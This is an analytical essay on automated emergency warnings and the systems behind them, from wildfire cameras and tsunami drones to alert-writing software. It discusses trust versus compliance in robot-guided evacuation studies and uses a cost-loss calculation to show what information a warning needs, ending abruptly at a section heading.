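# Trusting and explaining automated decisions in emergencies

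## What machines decide in an emergency, and what people cannot see

Emergency response automation uses sensors, software and control equipment to detect a hazard and start protective measures with little human involvement. The hazard may be an earthquake, flood, wildfire, gas leak or epidemic, and the measure may be anything from sending a text message to braking a train. Liu, Chu and Feng (2026), in *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System*, reviewed 198 studies and traced the field's history. People once recorded rainfall and tremors by hand, but satellites, radar and wireless sensors later replaced much of that work. The software that interprets the readings has also changed. Early systems in nuclear and chemical plants applied fixed rules written by experts, which made them easy to audit. Many newer systems use machine learning, in which a program learns from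 many past examples how to tell one case from another, and its designers may be unable to restate what it learned as a rule.

People usually expect to be able to ask why they were given an order. An emergency leaves little time to ask, because harm may follow the alarm within seconds or minutes, and the person who has to act may not know how large the danger is or where it is. If software made the decision, there may also be nobody available who knows the reason. How much this matters depends a good deal on what the software was doing, because "automated decision" covers jobs that have little in common.

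### Detecting, warning, instructing, acting

The most limited systems only detect a hazard and alert an official. ALERTCalifornia, a University of California San Diego programme, watches for wildfires with more than 1,200 cameras, according to Security Today's *AI Camera Network Boosts Early California Wildfire Detection* (2026). ALERTCalifornia describes the software as a machine-learned model that separates smoke from other particles in the air. When it detects smoke, it alerts a dispatch centre of Cal Fire, the state fire agency, where staff check the image before sending anyone. According to Cal Fire figures reported by GovTech, the cameras detected 1,668 of the 7,553 wildfires in the agency's territory in 2024, 636 of them before anyone had called 911. One alert came at 2:33 on a July morning for an unreported fire near Auburn, which crews put out before it spread beyond 30 by 30 feet.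 These figures don't include false alarms.

A system may also draft or send the warning. In October 2026, Grist described a trial of software from EM1, a start-up that sells to emergency managers (the government officials in charge of disaster response and recovery). Jeannette Sutton, a disaster researcher, gave EM1's model a flood alert that a New Mexico county had sent about the San Juan River. The alert misspelt "breached" and left out who was sending it, where the flood was and who had to leave. Within seconds the model produced a version that named the county, directed people to higher ground and warned them not to walk or drive through floodwater. Sutton thought it far better, but she is not a neutral judge, because EM1 used her work to train the model. The new version also left blanks for the location, the evacuation area and the official source of updates, which someone in San Juan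 County would still have to fill in.

In Sendai, in north-eastern Japan, drones with loudspeakers fly preset routes during a tsunami warning and call on people to evacuate. They work "entirely automatically with no manual operation needed", according to the City of Sendai's *Tsunami Evacuation Announcement Drone Operation*. A signal from J-Alert, the national emergency broadcast network, launches them (DroneLife, 2025). The city took its staff out of the process because some city employees and volunteer firefighters died in the 2011 tsunami while urging residents to flee. Staff also take time to gather at night or on holidays, a city official told Kyodo News in *Drones take flight in Japan's disaster efforts* (2025). The service began in October 2022, and the drones first flew in a real emergency in July 2025, after an earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula.

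Finally, a system may act directly, without having to persuade anyone. BART's *Earthquake Safety* describes such a system on the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid-transit network. When an earthquake alert arrives, trains automatically begin slowing to 27 mph, which takes about 20 seconds from 70 mph. A distant earthquake may give up to 50 seconds' notice, but one centred within the region gives none, and the only benefit then is that trains slow without waiting for someone to react. The system activated correctly in the magnitude 6.0 Napa earthquake of 2014, but BART acknowledges that no trains were running at 3:20 in the morning, so the event tested little beyond the trigger. Smart Cities World reports that the same kind of alert can shut gas or chemical lines at industrial sites and open firehouse doors before they jam.

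A system can move from one of these jobs to another. In September 2021, Metrolink, the commuter railway of southern California, installed software that used earthquake data to send train crews automatic messages to slow or stop. The next version, which used the same data, added automatic braking, according to METRO Magazine.

Engineers tend to divide the subject differently. Liu and colleagues distinguish four layers: monitoring, decision-making, response and control, and learning from feedback. An evacuation call to a beach and a command to a valve would both fall under response and control. But the two differ greatly when it comes to explanation, because people, unlike valves, can hesitate, refuse or ask why.

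### The dam, and three people who want to know why

In a hypothetical case, a dam stands above a city of 500,000 people. An automated monitoring system reads gauges inside the dam, and a machine-learned model predicts from the readings that the dam may fail. Without waiting for approval, the system sends a message to every phone in the city: "Leave now by the north road." The message does not mention the dam or the water, how long people have to leave, what is wrong with the other roads, or that a computer sent it.

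A member of the public who receives an emergency instruction has almost no other information. She cannot tell whether the danger is a flood, a fire or a gunman, and so cannot tell whether her own street is affected. Human officials put people in this position too. In May 2026 police in Austin, Texas, sent more than 1,300 residents an alert to "evacuate immediately", and about an hour later told the same people that a "shelter in place" had ended, though sheltering in place is the opposite of evacuating. In KEDT's *Austin Police commit to making emergency alerts clearer after confusing, 'spammy' texts* (2026), residents said they had to call the city's information line to find out about an armed suspect behind an apartment complex, and one thought the alert looked like a phishing scam. San Francisco's alerts also left out basic information. *The Civil Grand Jury Reviewed 329 Recent AlertSF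 Messages* (2026), published by the city's citizen watchdog, the San Francisco Civil Grand Jury, found that fewer than 5% named the responsible agency. Sending an order without an explanation is therefore a common human fault as well as a fault of automated systems, and some of the problems described below would exist without a computer.

The operator is the official, dispatcher, forecaster or crew member who supervises the system and may be able to stop it. At the dam, this is a duty officer who sees the gauge readings and the alarm. He knows that the danger is water and where it would come from. But he is short of time and may have no way to see how the system turned the readings into a forecast of failure, so he cannot judge the system he is watching. Grist reported a real case of this problem. After Hurricane Isaias reached the Gulf Coast in October 2026, a county emergency manager in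 Alabama asked a chatbot for a graphic of the local risk and published the result, which wrongly showed a "sting jet" of high winds threatening the coast. The manager evidently could not tell that it was wrong, and a meteorologist noticed the error.

An investigator is anyone who reconstructs the decision afterwards, whether an inquiry, a court, or the developer looking for a fault. Investigators have more time, and probably have the gauge readings. They are more likely to lack a record of what the system computed at that moment, or access to a model that belongs to a private company. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, examined 1,179 AI products that might serve disaster work. Companies claimed to follow either of two leading standards for AI governance for fewer than 1% of these products, and only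 one of the two standards allows outside certification. To judge whether a product's AI is responsibly governed, buyers depend mostly on what the company chooses to tell them. Investigators with legal powers can demand more, but they can't obtain a log if none was kept.

### What exactly is hidden

The six-word dam message leaves out three kinds of information. The first is hazard information, which covers what the danger is, how severe it is, where it is and when it will arrive. The second is the reasoning from that information to the action, such as why people should leave the city instead of climbing to the upper floors, and why they should take the north road. The third is how the model works, in this case how it turned a set of pressure readings into an estimate that the dam would fail.

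A decision is opaque to a person if they cannot find out the reasons for it in the time available. Opacity therefore depends on who needs to understand the decision and how long they have, as well as on the software.

Suppose the dam system uses no machine learning, only a gauge and a rule that sends the order when the pressure passes a fixed value. An engineer could explain the rule in a sentence, but a resident who has never heard of it would know no more about why the message came than if a neural network (a machine-learned model built from many adjustable numbers) had sent it. The real systems that affect people most directly are similarly simple. Sendai's drones follow a trigger and a preset route. BART's system is simple too, but that doesn't help a passenger understand why the train has suddenly slowed.

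Suppose an evacuation order comes from a neural network, and nobody can say exactly how the network produced it. A resident who sees brown water coming up her street can still judge whether an order to go uphill makes sense. California's fire dispatchers are in a similar position every day. Their smoke detector is a learned model that draws a red box on the camera picture around whatever it has picked out, so that officials can quickly verify it, as Governor of California's *ICYMI* (2023) explains. One dispatcher described the box to KESQ as "what it's decided is smoke and needs a second set of eyes". She does not need to know how the model works, because she can look at the hill. This check depends on smoke being visible. A duty officer cannot see water pressure inside a dam, so the workings of the model matter more there, since little else is available to check.

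People can know what the hazard is without knowing why they were alerted to it. In December 2024, San Francisco sent a tsunami alert to the whole city, although only coastal areas were threatened. Someone well inland could have known that the danger was a tsunami but not why she had received the alert. The San Francisco Civil Grand Jury also found that the city had no written criteria for using its most powerful alert channel and that staff decided case by case. Without such criteria, even a well-meaning official might have no settled reason to give for an alert.

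It follows that a remedy for one kind of concealment may do nothing for another. Publishing the dam model's code would be of great use to an investigator and none to a family loading a car. Adding "the dam may fail" to the message would transform the family's position and tell the investigator nothing. (Whether the family then trusts the system, and whether it leaves, are separate matters again.)

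### How far automation had gone by late 2026

At least in the United States, where most of the recent evidence comes from, most systems still advise a human, who makes the decision.

Many products are available. Jensen and colleagues collected products from 717 companies between October 2025 and March 2026, and 53% of the products were for the response phase of a disaster. They did not observe which offices used which products or how well any of them performed. For data on use, they rely on a 2025 survey by Argonne National Laboratory, in which AI was the least accessible of eight technologies. Only 11% of local offices had an AI resource in-house, and the share of state offices was no higher. Among rural, suburban and small jurisdictions, 39% could not get access to AI at all. These figures probably understate current use, because they are more than a year old and the field has moved quickly.

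Two of the researchers discussed the findings in a RAND podcast, *Can AI Change How We Deal with Disasters?* (2026). One of them, Glen Woodbury, described a possible tool that would combine fire spread, weather, traffic and camera data to flag a changing evacuation problem, and added, "The emergency manager still makes the decision." He also said that officials often use AI without knowing it, because it is built into forecasting, mapping and translation products. An operator using one of these products may not realise that there is a model to question.

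Greenberg and Anderson (2026) heard much the same from the officials and experts they consulted for *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management*, a companion study for Aspen Digital. Their 49 participants came from 37 organisations and are not a representative sample. Sophisticated AI was "not widespread" among emergency managers, and the most common use of AI was chatbots for research, notes, translation and planning, sometimes through personal accounts. The closest example to automatic public warning was one city's project to build dispatch software that would automate notifications, subject to human approval.

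Grist reported that most emergency management agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, but the specialists it interviewed were certain that many managers already write alerts with chatbots and do not admit it. Nobody seems to have counted how many do, so this remains expert opinion, though Sutton's trainees often show her polished alerts that they drafted in seconds with ChatGPT or Gemini. Around a hundred government agencies and school districts have contracts with EM1. They use its software to work on plans, and none of them uses it to automate extreme-weather alerts. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in a Michigan county, would let a chatbot draft his messages in a disaster but wants to keep control of sending them.

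Newer work also leans towards AI that advises people. In November, Texas A&M University announced a tool that sorts disaster, weather and humanitarian reports so that emergency staff can find what they need (*Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication*, 2026). Domfeh and Dancy (2025) reviewed 51 studies in *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* and found that AI mostly supported human responders. However, they had searched for collaboration between humans and AI, so they were unlikely to find much else.

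Together with the trains and the drones, this suggests a pattern. When a machine already acts or gives orders with no human in between, the time is very short and the logic is a trigger with a preset response. When the logic comes from machine learning, a person usually stands between the model and the public. The imaginary dam system is an exception because it uses a learned model to send an unreviewed order to half a million people, and none of the real systems described above does both. The unofficial chatbots may come closer to it than any product on the market, because a hurried manager can paste in a draft and send it without reading it, even though he has technically made the decision.

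## Trust and compliance are different things

Suppose the dam message goes out and most of the city leaves by the north road. The mayor can't tell from the traffic whether people trust the warning system. Some drivers may have believed the message, some may have copied their neighbours, and some may have thought it was probably a hoax but left in case it wasn't. They may behave quite differently at the next alarm, so it helps to distinguish trust, which is what people think of a system, from compliance, which is what they do when it sends an order.

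### The terms

John Lee and Katrina See defined trust in 2004 as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when that individual is uncertain and vulnerable (quoted in Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, *The Development of Overtrust*, 2021). The agent can be a person or a machine. Both conditions matter, because someone has little need to trust the dam system if she can see the water for herself, or if she lives in another city and loses nothing when the system is wrong.

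Compliance is an act, namely doing what the system instructs. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, take this sense of the word from a 2004 paper on hazard warnings by Joachim Meyer. Its counterpart is reliance, which means taking no precautions of one's own while the system is silent. A family below the dam who never check the river, because no alarm has come, are relying on the system even though it has never told them to do anything. Compliance and reliance can change separately: a few false alarms might make the family slower to leave without making them watch the river. (Many authors use "reliance" more loosely, for any use of a machine.)

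In an experiment by Ullrich and colleagues, 110 people imagined taking a four-week safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day they chose between an excursion, during which they could not call anyone, and a dull drive to another village to check on the cat. The robot worked almost perfectly for the first three weeks, and as it kept working, the participants' trust rose quickly and they checked less often. In the fourth week it failed on three consecutive days, and the cat died if the participant had chosen the excursion on those days.

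Overtrust means trusting a system more than its performance warrants. *Overtrust in the Robotic Age* (Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, 2018) explains it as a misunderstanding of risk, in which a person underestimates how likely the robot is to fail, how much they would lose if it did, or both. On this account, overtrust involves a mistaken belief, which an observer cannot identify from the route alone when someone follows a robot through a building.

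Swift trust, a term from research on organisations and military teams, is trust between people who must work together before they have any experience of each other. According to Weerawardhana and colleagues, such people rely on cues such as a stranger's role, apparent ability and reputation. The researchers call the equivalent between people and machines "instantaneous trust". Hardly anyone has been through the evacuation of a whole city, so nearly everyone who received the dam message would have to form instantaneous trust, if they trusted the system at all.

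### Each without the other

A resident can comply fully with a warning without trusting the system that sent it. She might get the six-word dam message, think it is probably a scam, as one recipient of the Austin police alert did, and leave anyway because a flood could kill her and a false alarm would only waste her evening. She might have done the same after finding an anonymous note on her windscreen.

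Her neighbour trusts the system and is convinced that the message is right. He disobeys it anyway and drives south to fetch his mother, who lives off the south road and cannot walk.

Real cases like the neighbour's are easy to find outside disasters. *Taking a leap of faith* (Nichele, Weerawardhana and Lu, 2025) describes interviews that Schenhals and colleagues held with patients who had just left an American emergency department. Some patients did not follow their instructions because they did not understand them, and others struggled to book the follow-up appointment. Neither reason involves distrust, though other patients did think the instructions were not worth following. A hospital that blamed distrust for all of this would work on its reputation, when fixing its booking line might help more.

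Trust and compliance tend to go together. Nichele and colleagues also cite a nationwide American analysis by Kim and Oh (2015), which found that public confidence in federal authorities significantly increased compliance in emergencies. This is good evidence that trust matters across a population, but it cannot show why any particular person left. Much of the research on emergency robots nevertheless infers individuals' trust from their compliance.

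### People who followed a faulty robot

In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology published *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, which other researchers often cite as a case of people trusting a machine too much. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how the researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, without telling them the real purpose. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot, with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, to a conference room. A hidden researcher steered the robot. For some volunteers it went straight there, but for others it first entered the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

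The volunteers then shut the door, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in through had exit signs over it, but to get back to it they had to go through the smoky hallway.

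In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, although half of them had watched it blunder minutes earlier. Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor (*Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*) that his team had expected some people to trust the robot, but "we didn't expect 100 percent of people would."

The team then tried other kinds of failure on the remaining volunteers. In one version, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, it made obvious errors during the emergency, pointing towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Participants questioned the robot's directions only when it made errors during the emergency, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute, and even then some headed for the dark room.

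Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left by the marked exit. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, so the five who didn't must have been among the 16 people in the follow-ups. The often-repeated claim that everybody followed is therefore true only of the main experiment. The follow-ups tested the most alarming failures, but they involved very few people.

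The researchers suspected that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure. Wagner, one of the researchers, thought that people overestimate how much robots know about the world.

### People who followed a crowd

Three years later, Nayyar and Wagner reported nearly the opposite result in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2019). They paid 480 people three dollars each to walk through a simulated office on their own computers. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, either directly or by way of a pointless figure of eight. Then an alert announced an emergency and a timer began counting down from 40 seconds. The two exits were equally far away and out of sight.

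Nayyar and Wagner varied whether the robot had made the earlier error, whether a crowd of animated people ran towards the other exit, and how the robot gave directions. In half the conditions, the robot led the participant all the way ("shepherding"). In the rest, stationary robots pointed the way from one junction to the next. The percentages below show how many participants followed the robot in each condition, out of about 60.

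| How the robot guided people | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Led them, no earlier error | 75% | 45% |
| Led them, after an earlier error | 60% | 12% |
| Pointed the way, no earlier error | 27% | 2% |
| Pointed the way, after an earlier error | 19% | 3% |

*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 78% of participants followed a crowd running the other way when the robot leading them had already made a mistake. With no crowd, a clear majority followed the same faulty robot. The crowd condition was the baseline for a later experiment on robots that give reasons.

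The crowd drew people away, and the robot's earlier error also had a larger effect when the crowd was present. Without the crowd, the error cut the share of participants who followed a leading robot by 15 percentage points, from 75% to 60%. With the crowd, it cut the share by 33 points. Participants seem to have acted more on what they thought of the robot when they had somewhere else to go. The crowd also gave participants extra information, so Nayyar and Wagner compared the conditions with and without a crowd only descriptively, and this pattern is suggestive.

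The bottom half of the table supports the same conclusion. A robot that pointed had the same record as one that led, yet far fewer people followed its directions. People may have trusted it less, but they may also have misread the gesture or been unable to see the next robot.

It is hard to say how much of this carries over to a real fire, since participants at a computer are not exposed to smoke. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) acknowledges that his laboratory had "mixed results" when it tried to confirm its simulations with physical experiments. In the simulation without a crowd, 40% of participants abandoned a leading robot that had erred, but nobody did in the main 2016 experiment, which took place in a smoke-filled building.

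A later physical experiment also found very high compliance. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, set off a smoke alarm without warning during what their 112 subjects thought was an ordinary robot study. A robot offered to lead them to a distant and less familiar exit, and about 95% followed. The experiment tested individuals and groups with two evacuation systems, and the one that used several robots got people out faster. The result shows that people readily follow robots in a real building, but by itself it is little evidence of overtrust, which depends on how much confidence the robots had earned.

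### What people say about their reasons

Most of this work infers trust from behaviour. Wagner (2021) uses the percentage of people who follow a robot to measure both their trust in it and its usefulness. Ullrich and colleagues more cautiously call the decision to use a system a "proxy" for trust and acknowledge that other factors may affect that decision.

In three pilot studies, Weerawardhana and colleagues asked people why they would comply with a robot's request, and deliberately avoided mentioning trust. All three studies used the same three scenarios. In the first, a fire alarm is sounding, and an unfamiliar robot says that this is not a drill and asks the person to follow it to the assembly point. In the second, a robot asks the person to place a driving licence or other identification on its back. In the third, a robot says that a nearby cleaning robot has malfunctioned and asks the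 person to unplug its internet cable.

In the first pilot, 46 people at a university watched videos and were interviewed afterwards. The videos featured either TIAGo, a robot with a roughly human upper body, or Turtlebot, a small box on wheels. In the third pilot, 50 people responded to the scenarios online and were then asked whether it would help to know that a specialist, such as a fire marshal, had deployed the robot. The table gives the share who said they would comply.

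| | Fire | Identification | Cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, TIAGo | 93% | 25% | 66% |
| Video, Turtlebot | 79% | 38% | 88% |
| Online, no further information | 94% | 26% | 32% |
| Online, specialist deployed the robot | 96% | 38% | 44% |

Almost everyone would follow an unfamiliar robot out of a fire, but most would refuse to hand it their driving licence. The specialist made little difference in the fire scenario because almost everyone was already willing to follow the robot. The rise from 94% to 96% is one person out of 50. Weerawardhana and colleagues claim that in every scenario the specialist persuaded more than 20% of those who had refused, but their figures give about 16% for the identification request and 18% for the cable.

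In the second pilot, another 50 people rated how persuasive six assurances would be. For the fire, these were a statistic, a flat guarantee of safety, a report that colleagues had reached safety at the assembly point, background information about that point, a gesture towards the evacuation notice on the wall, and a repetition of the instruction. Repetition got the most top ratings, with 12, followed by the gesture with 11. But the flat guarantee had the highest average rating, 3.92 out of 6, compared with 3.62 for repetition.

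Weerawardhana and colleagues conclude that repetition was enough in the fire, and Nichele and colleagues later summarised the finding as people not needing an assurance at all. This overstates the evidence, which rests on 12 of the 50 participants. The study also found no statistically significant evidence that the scenario changed which assurance people preferred. In the written comments, which are more useful, participants asked above all for brevity, and one remarked that statistics do not seem important to someone who needs to get out.

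The reasons people gave for following the robot out of the fire are more informative than the percentages. Three of them described having no better option, which is different from having confidence in the robot. One had no idea where else to go, "so my only option is to follow". Another was alone in an unfamiliar building and expected to panic. A third would rather gamble that the robot belonged to the organisation than risk being caught in the fire.

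All of these answers are stated intentions, since nobody in the three pilots was in danger or had to follow any instructions. The cable scenario shows how unstable such answers can be. Between 66% and 88% of the people who watched a video said they would pull the cable out, but only 32% of those asked online did. The two groups differed in more than how the scene was presented, so it is unclear what caused the gap. Wagner (2021) gives a more general reason for caution, because people's recorded movements in his experiments often conflicted with what they said about their own behaviour.

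### Did they overtrust the robot?

The usual reading of the 2016 experiment is an argument with four premises:

1. The robot had shown that it was unreliable.
2. The participants followed it anyway.
3. People who follow a machine in an emergency trust it.
4. Trusting a machine that has shown itself to be unreliable is overtrust.

If all four are true, the participants overtrusted the robot. Researchers in this field have often treated that conclusion as settled. For example, *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), by members of the same research programme, states that the work had "definitely demonstrated" a tendency to overtrust evacuation robots. They were building a virtual-reality system to study factors not yet explored, including people's existing attitudes to automation, the cause of the emergency and how humanlike the robot looks.

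Nobody disputes that the participants followed the robot, but its unreliability is a little less certain. Half the people in the main experiment had seen it perform properly, so following it was not a sign of overtrust. The others had seen it get lost on the way to a meeting room, which suggested it was a poor guide but didn't prove that its fire exits were programmed incorrectly. People also vary in what they count as a failure. When Nayyar and Wagner tested their own figure-of-eight detour beforehand, only 64% rated the robot's performance as bad.

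The assumption that following shows trust is much weaker. Weerawardhana and colleagues dispute it by citing Lee and See's description of trust as involving a "risky choice", which means a person must feel at risk and have a choice. In a fire in an unknown building, with smoke in the air and a machine that appears able to lead them out, people may not feel they have a choice. Weerawardhana and colleagues conclude that compliance in these conditions does not necessarily imply trust. They consider the request for identification a better test, because it involves some risk and people can easily say no.

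A small calculation shows why the missing alternative matters. Suppose that when no other way out is visible, 95 of every 100 people who trust a robot will follow it, and so will 90 of every 100 who do not. Seeing someone follow then multiplies the odds that they trust the robot by 95/90, or about 1.06, which is almost no evidence. Now suppose a second exit is in plain view, and that 60 of the trusting and 15 of the distrusting follow. The same observation now multiplies the odds by four. (These numbers are invented, but any numbers with the same pattern would make the point.)

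The main experiment has this problem in an extreme form. Every participant followed the robot, whether or not they had seen it fail, so their behaviour cannot show whether the errors had no effect on trust or reduced it considerably, but not enough to send anyone through the smoke. Robinette and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether using the robot meant that they trusted it, but Weerawardhana and colleagues object that the question may have prompted the answer.

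Participants in a laboratory may also follow a robot out of politeness, to finish the experiment, or because they don't believe there is a fire. Wagner (2021) accepts that a convincing emergency is hard to stage when people know they are in a study.

Lack of choice explains compliance better in the imagined fire of Weerawardhana and colleagues than in Robinette's real building, where participants had recently walked in through a marked exit. That exit was on the far side of the smoke, but three people left through it. Lack of choice also does not easily explain why anyone would head for a dark room with furniture in front of it. The participants who did so are the experiment's best evidence for overtrust, but they came from a group of 16 that the researchers had divided among several kinds of failure, so any estimate of how common such behaviour is would be little better than a guess.

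The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people in a smoky building will comply with a robot that has recently failed, which is dangerous whatever they think of it. It gives much weaker evidence that they overtrust it. Designers should make the robot's limits more obvious if people do overtrust it. But if people follow it because they see no other way out, a warning would only frighten them, and lighting up the other exit would be better. In the dam case, that would mean telling people about the other roads.

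Treating compliance as proof of trust could also reward bad design. Weerawardhana and colleagues suggest that where immediate compliance is critical to safety, it may be expedient to pressure people until they feel they have no choice. That could well empty a building faster, but a developer who then cited the high compliance rate as evidence of public trust would be mistaking the effect of pressure for trust.

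### Trust without a track record

People who have no experience of a machine must base any trust in it on something else. In the third pilot of Weerawardhana and colleagues, 40 of the 50 participants said that in the fire it would be persuasive, or would add to their confidence, if the organisation behind the robot specialised in fire evacuation. Thirty-six said the same of a good reputation, and only 18 of non-profit status. In the cat-feeding experiment, however, other people's reports about the robot had little or only temporary effect once participants had their own experience of it. The two findings are compatible, since reputation probably matters most when people have nothing else to judge by, as is nearly always the case in an evacuation.

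Such assurances can also raise suspicion. One participant said that a specialist's involvement would increase their confidence, then added that "the robot could be lying". Unless people can check a robot's claim about who sent it, they will believe the claim only as much as they trust the robot. Participants suggested signs or emails in advance, so that they would already know that robots worked in the building.

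Emergency professionals describe a similar dependence on institutions. Nichele and colleagues surveyed 26 of them in the United Kingdom between February and August 2023. Seventeen worked in fire and rescue, four in medicine, and three in emergency management or research; the other two were a cave rescuer and an operator of underwater systems. Asked how they get strangers to follow instructions, eight mentioned the trust people already have in the institution. Sixteen mentioned clear and simple messages, and several stressed a calm manner and visible authority such as a uniform. Five said they explain why they are asking people to act.

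One firefighter wrote that the public always follows fire service instructions and that he or she had never seen anyone breach a cordon. Another complained that when firefighters assist the police, they get "tarred" with the public's suspicion of the police. If that is right, people may be judging rescuers more by the agencies they work with than by their competence. The same could happen to a warning system that shares a channel or logo with an unpopular agency.

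Nineteen of the 26 respondents agreed that autonomous systems could issue instructions, six neither agreed nor disagreed, and one disagreed. They thought the systems would be most useful for reaching places that are difficult or dangerous for people and for passing on information. Eight worried about reliability, four about whether a machine could adapt to the situation, and three about accountability. Some expected the public to resist instructions from something so impersonal, but people in the experiments with smoke did not.

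The survey reports what a small group of volunteers believe works, and most of them belong to a service that considers itself well liked. Its question about what a message needs to achieve "trust and compliance" treats the two as a single result, so the answers don't show which of them a uniform or a calm voice produces. The answers do suggest that rescuers depend heavily on people knowing who they are. The dam message doesn't name its sender, so even a resident who fully trusts the city's engineers can't know that the order came from their system.

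## What a person must know to judge an instruction

Even if the dam message named its sender and a resident believed it completely, she would still have to decide whether to leave. Leaving would certainly be a burden, while staying would do her no harm unless the water reached her home, in which case she may lose everything. She can't learn from "Leave now by the north road" how likely the water is to reach her home, how bad the damage would be or how long she has. A simple calculation shows which of these omissions does the most harm.

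### The cost-loss rule

Forecasters and economists use a simple rule to decide whether a precaution is worth taking. Let p be the chance that the hazard catches someone who takes no precaution, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of acting. The cost-loss rule is to act if

p × L > C

or, equivalently, if p is greater than C ÷ L. A fruit grower who can protect a $2,000 crop by spending $100 on heaters should light them whenever the chance of a killing frost is above 5%. The rule assumes that the precaution works.

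Suppose that floods come to the dam on 1 day in 1,000, and that the detector raises the alarm on 99% of flood days and 0.1% of other days. Over a million days there would be 1,000 floods, and the detector would catch 990 of them. It would also give 999 false alarms on the 999,000 days without a flood, so only about half its alarms would be true. Even a well-made detector can have this problem, because floods are so rare that a tiny rate of false alarms produces about as many alarms as the floods do.

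Suppose also that the flood would reach 5,000 of the 500,000 people who get the message, and that C is 1 and L is 200, so being caught once is as bad as evacuating for nothing 200 times. If a resident doesn't know where the water will go, her chance of being caught is about half of 1%, or 0.5%. Her threshold for evacuating is 1 ÷ 200, also 0.5%, so even if she trusts the detector exactly as much as she should, she still can't tell whether to leave.

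Now add a few words to the message: the flood will reach only homes below the railway line. The 5,000 people below the line face a chance of about 50%, a hundred times the threshold, and should go. The other 495,000 face almost no danger and can stay at home. The detector is no more accurate than before, but the cost of evacuating falls from 500,000 units per alarm, if the whole city leaves, to 5,000. (If nobody left, the average loss per alarm would also be about 500,000.)

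### Severity, timing and source

The resident also needs some idea of L, but the dam message doesn't mention water. If the danger is a few inches of water in the cellar, L might be 20, which raises her threshold to 5%. If the danger is a wave that would carry the house away, L might be 2,000, and the threshold falls to 0.05%. The table shows what she should do in each case.

| What she knows about location | Chance of being caught | L = 20 | L = 200 | L = 2,000 |
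|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5% | Stay | Too close to call | Leave |
| Her street will flood | 50% | Leave | Leave | Leave |
| Her street will stay dry | Almost 0% | Stay | Stay | Stay |

Severity changes the answer only in the top row. A resident with a 50% chance of being caught should leave whenever L is greater than 2, so she barely needs to know how deep the water will be. Information about location can therefore partly replace information about severity, and vice versa, and a resident is worst off when a message omits both.

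Some weeks after the Thomas Fire of 2017, heavy rain threatened the burnt hillsides above Montecito, and Santa Barbara County, California, had to tell residents how severe the danger was. Grist reports that the county alerted everyone in the "voluntary evacuation zone" from the fire and told them to stay alert and be ready to leave. Most of them should have left at once. Many took the notice as optional, and others didn't want to evacuate for the second time in a month. The mudslide killed 23 people and injured more than 160. Residents had been told what the hazard was and where to expect it, but the word "voluntary" suggested a much less severe threat than the one they faced.

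Timing matters because the precaution may not work. A person can leave and still meet the flood on the road. If q is the chance of that happening, leaving is worthwhile only if

(p − q) × L > C

For a resident below the railway line, p is 50% and L is 200. Even if traffic gives her a 40% chance of being caught in her car, leaving saves her 20 units on average for a cost of 1. But if the water is twenty minutes away and the north road runs beside the river, q could exceed p, and she would do better to go upstairs. For someone whose street will stay dry, any danger on the road makes leaving a mistake. Residents can learn from the word "now" in the dam message when to start, but not how long the journey can safely take.

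People doubt that a message is genuine when it doesn't name its source. Suppose the resident thinks there is an even chance that it is a hoax. If the message gives no location, her p falls from 0.5% to 0.25%, and at L = 200 she should stay. If it names her street, her p falls from 50% to 25%, and she should still leave. In that case, she should stay only if she thinks the chance that the message is genuine is below 1%. A specific warning can therefore be worth following even when its source is very doubtful, though this may change if hoaxers start naming streets too.

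Even a complete message cannot settle whether each household should leave, because the sender doesn't know how hard leaving would be for them. One household may lose an evening, another may lose a day's wages, and someone on oxygen may face a dangerous journey. The sender can give the probability of the hazard and an honest description of the harm it could do to those who stay, but people have to judge for themselves what leaving would involve.

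### Telling people the odds

Public forecasts seldom include the chance that they are right, partly because officials fear people will misunderstand it. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc tested that fear in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012). In three experiments, participants played the manager of a road maintenance company, deciding whether to pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty if they iced over. This is a cost-loss problem in which money is at stake instead of lives. Some participants saw only a forecast of the overnight low. Others also saw how uncertain it was, and some received advice about whether to salt, much like an ordinary warning.

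Participants who saw the uncertainty trusted the forecast more and made better decisions overall, salting more often when they should have and less often when it was unnecessary. Less accurate forecasts still harmed their decisions, but less than they harmed the decisions of people with a conventional forecast. Advice alone didn't improve decisions, but advice combined with the uncertainty gave the best results.

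"Leave now by the north road" is advice by itself, so the experiments are evidence against it. But the experiments differed from a dam failure: participants had no reason to be frightened and could learn from one night to the next, whereas most people evacuate a city at most once in their lives. It also matters which probability the message contains. "There is a 50% chance that the dam will fail" would be true for the whole city, but a resident needs to know the chance that the water will reach her, which could be 50% or practically zero. Giving a probability without a location might well lead the wrong people to evacuate.

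### How people decide

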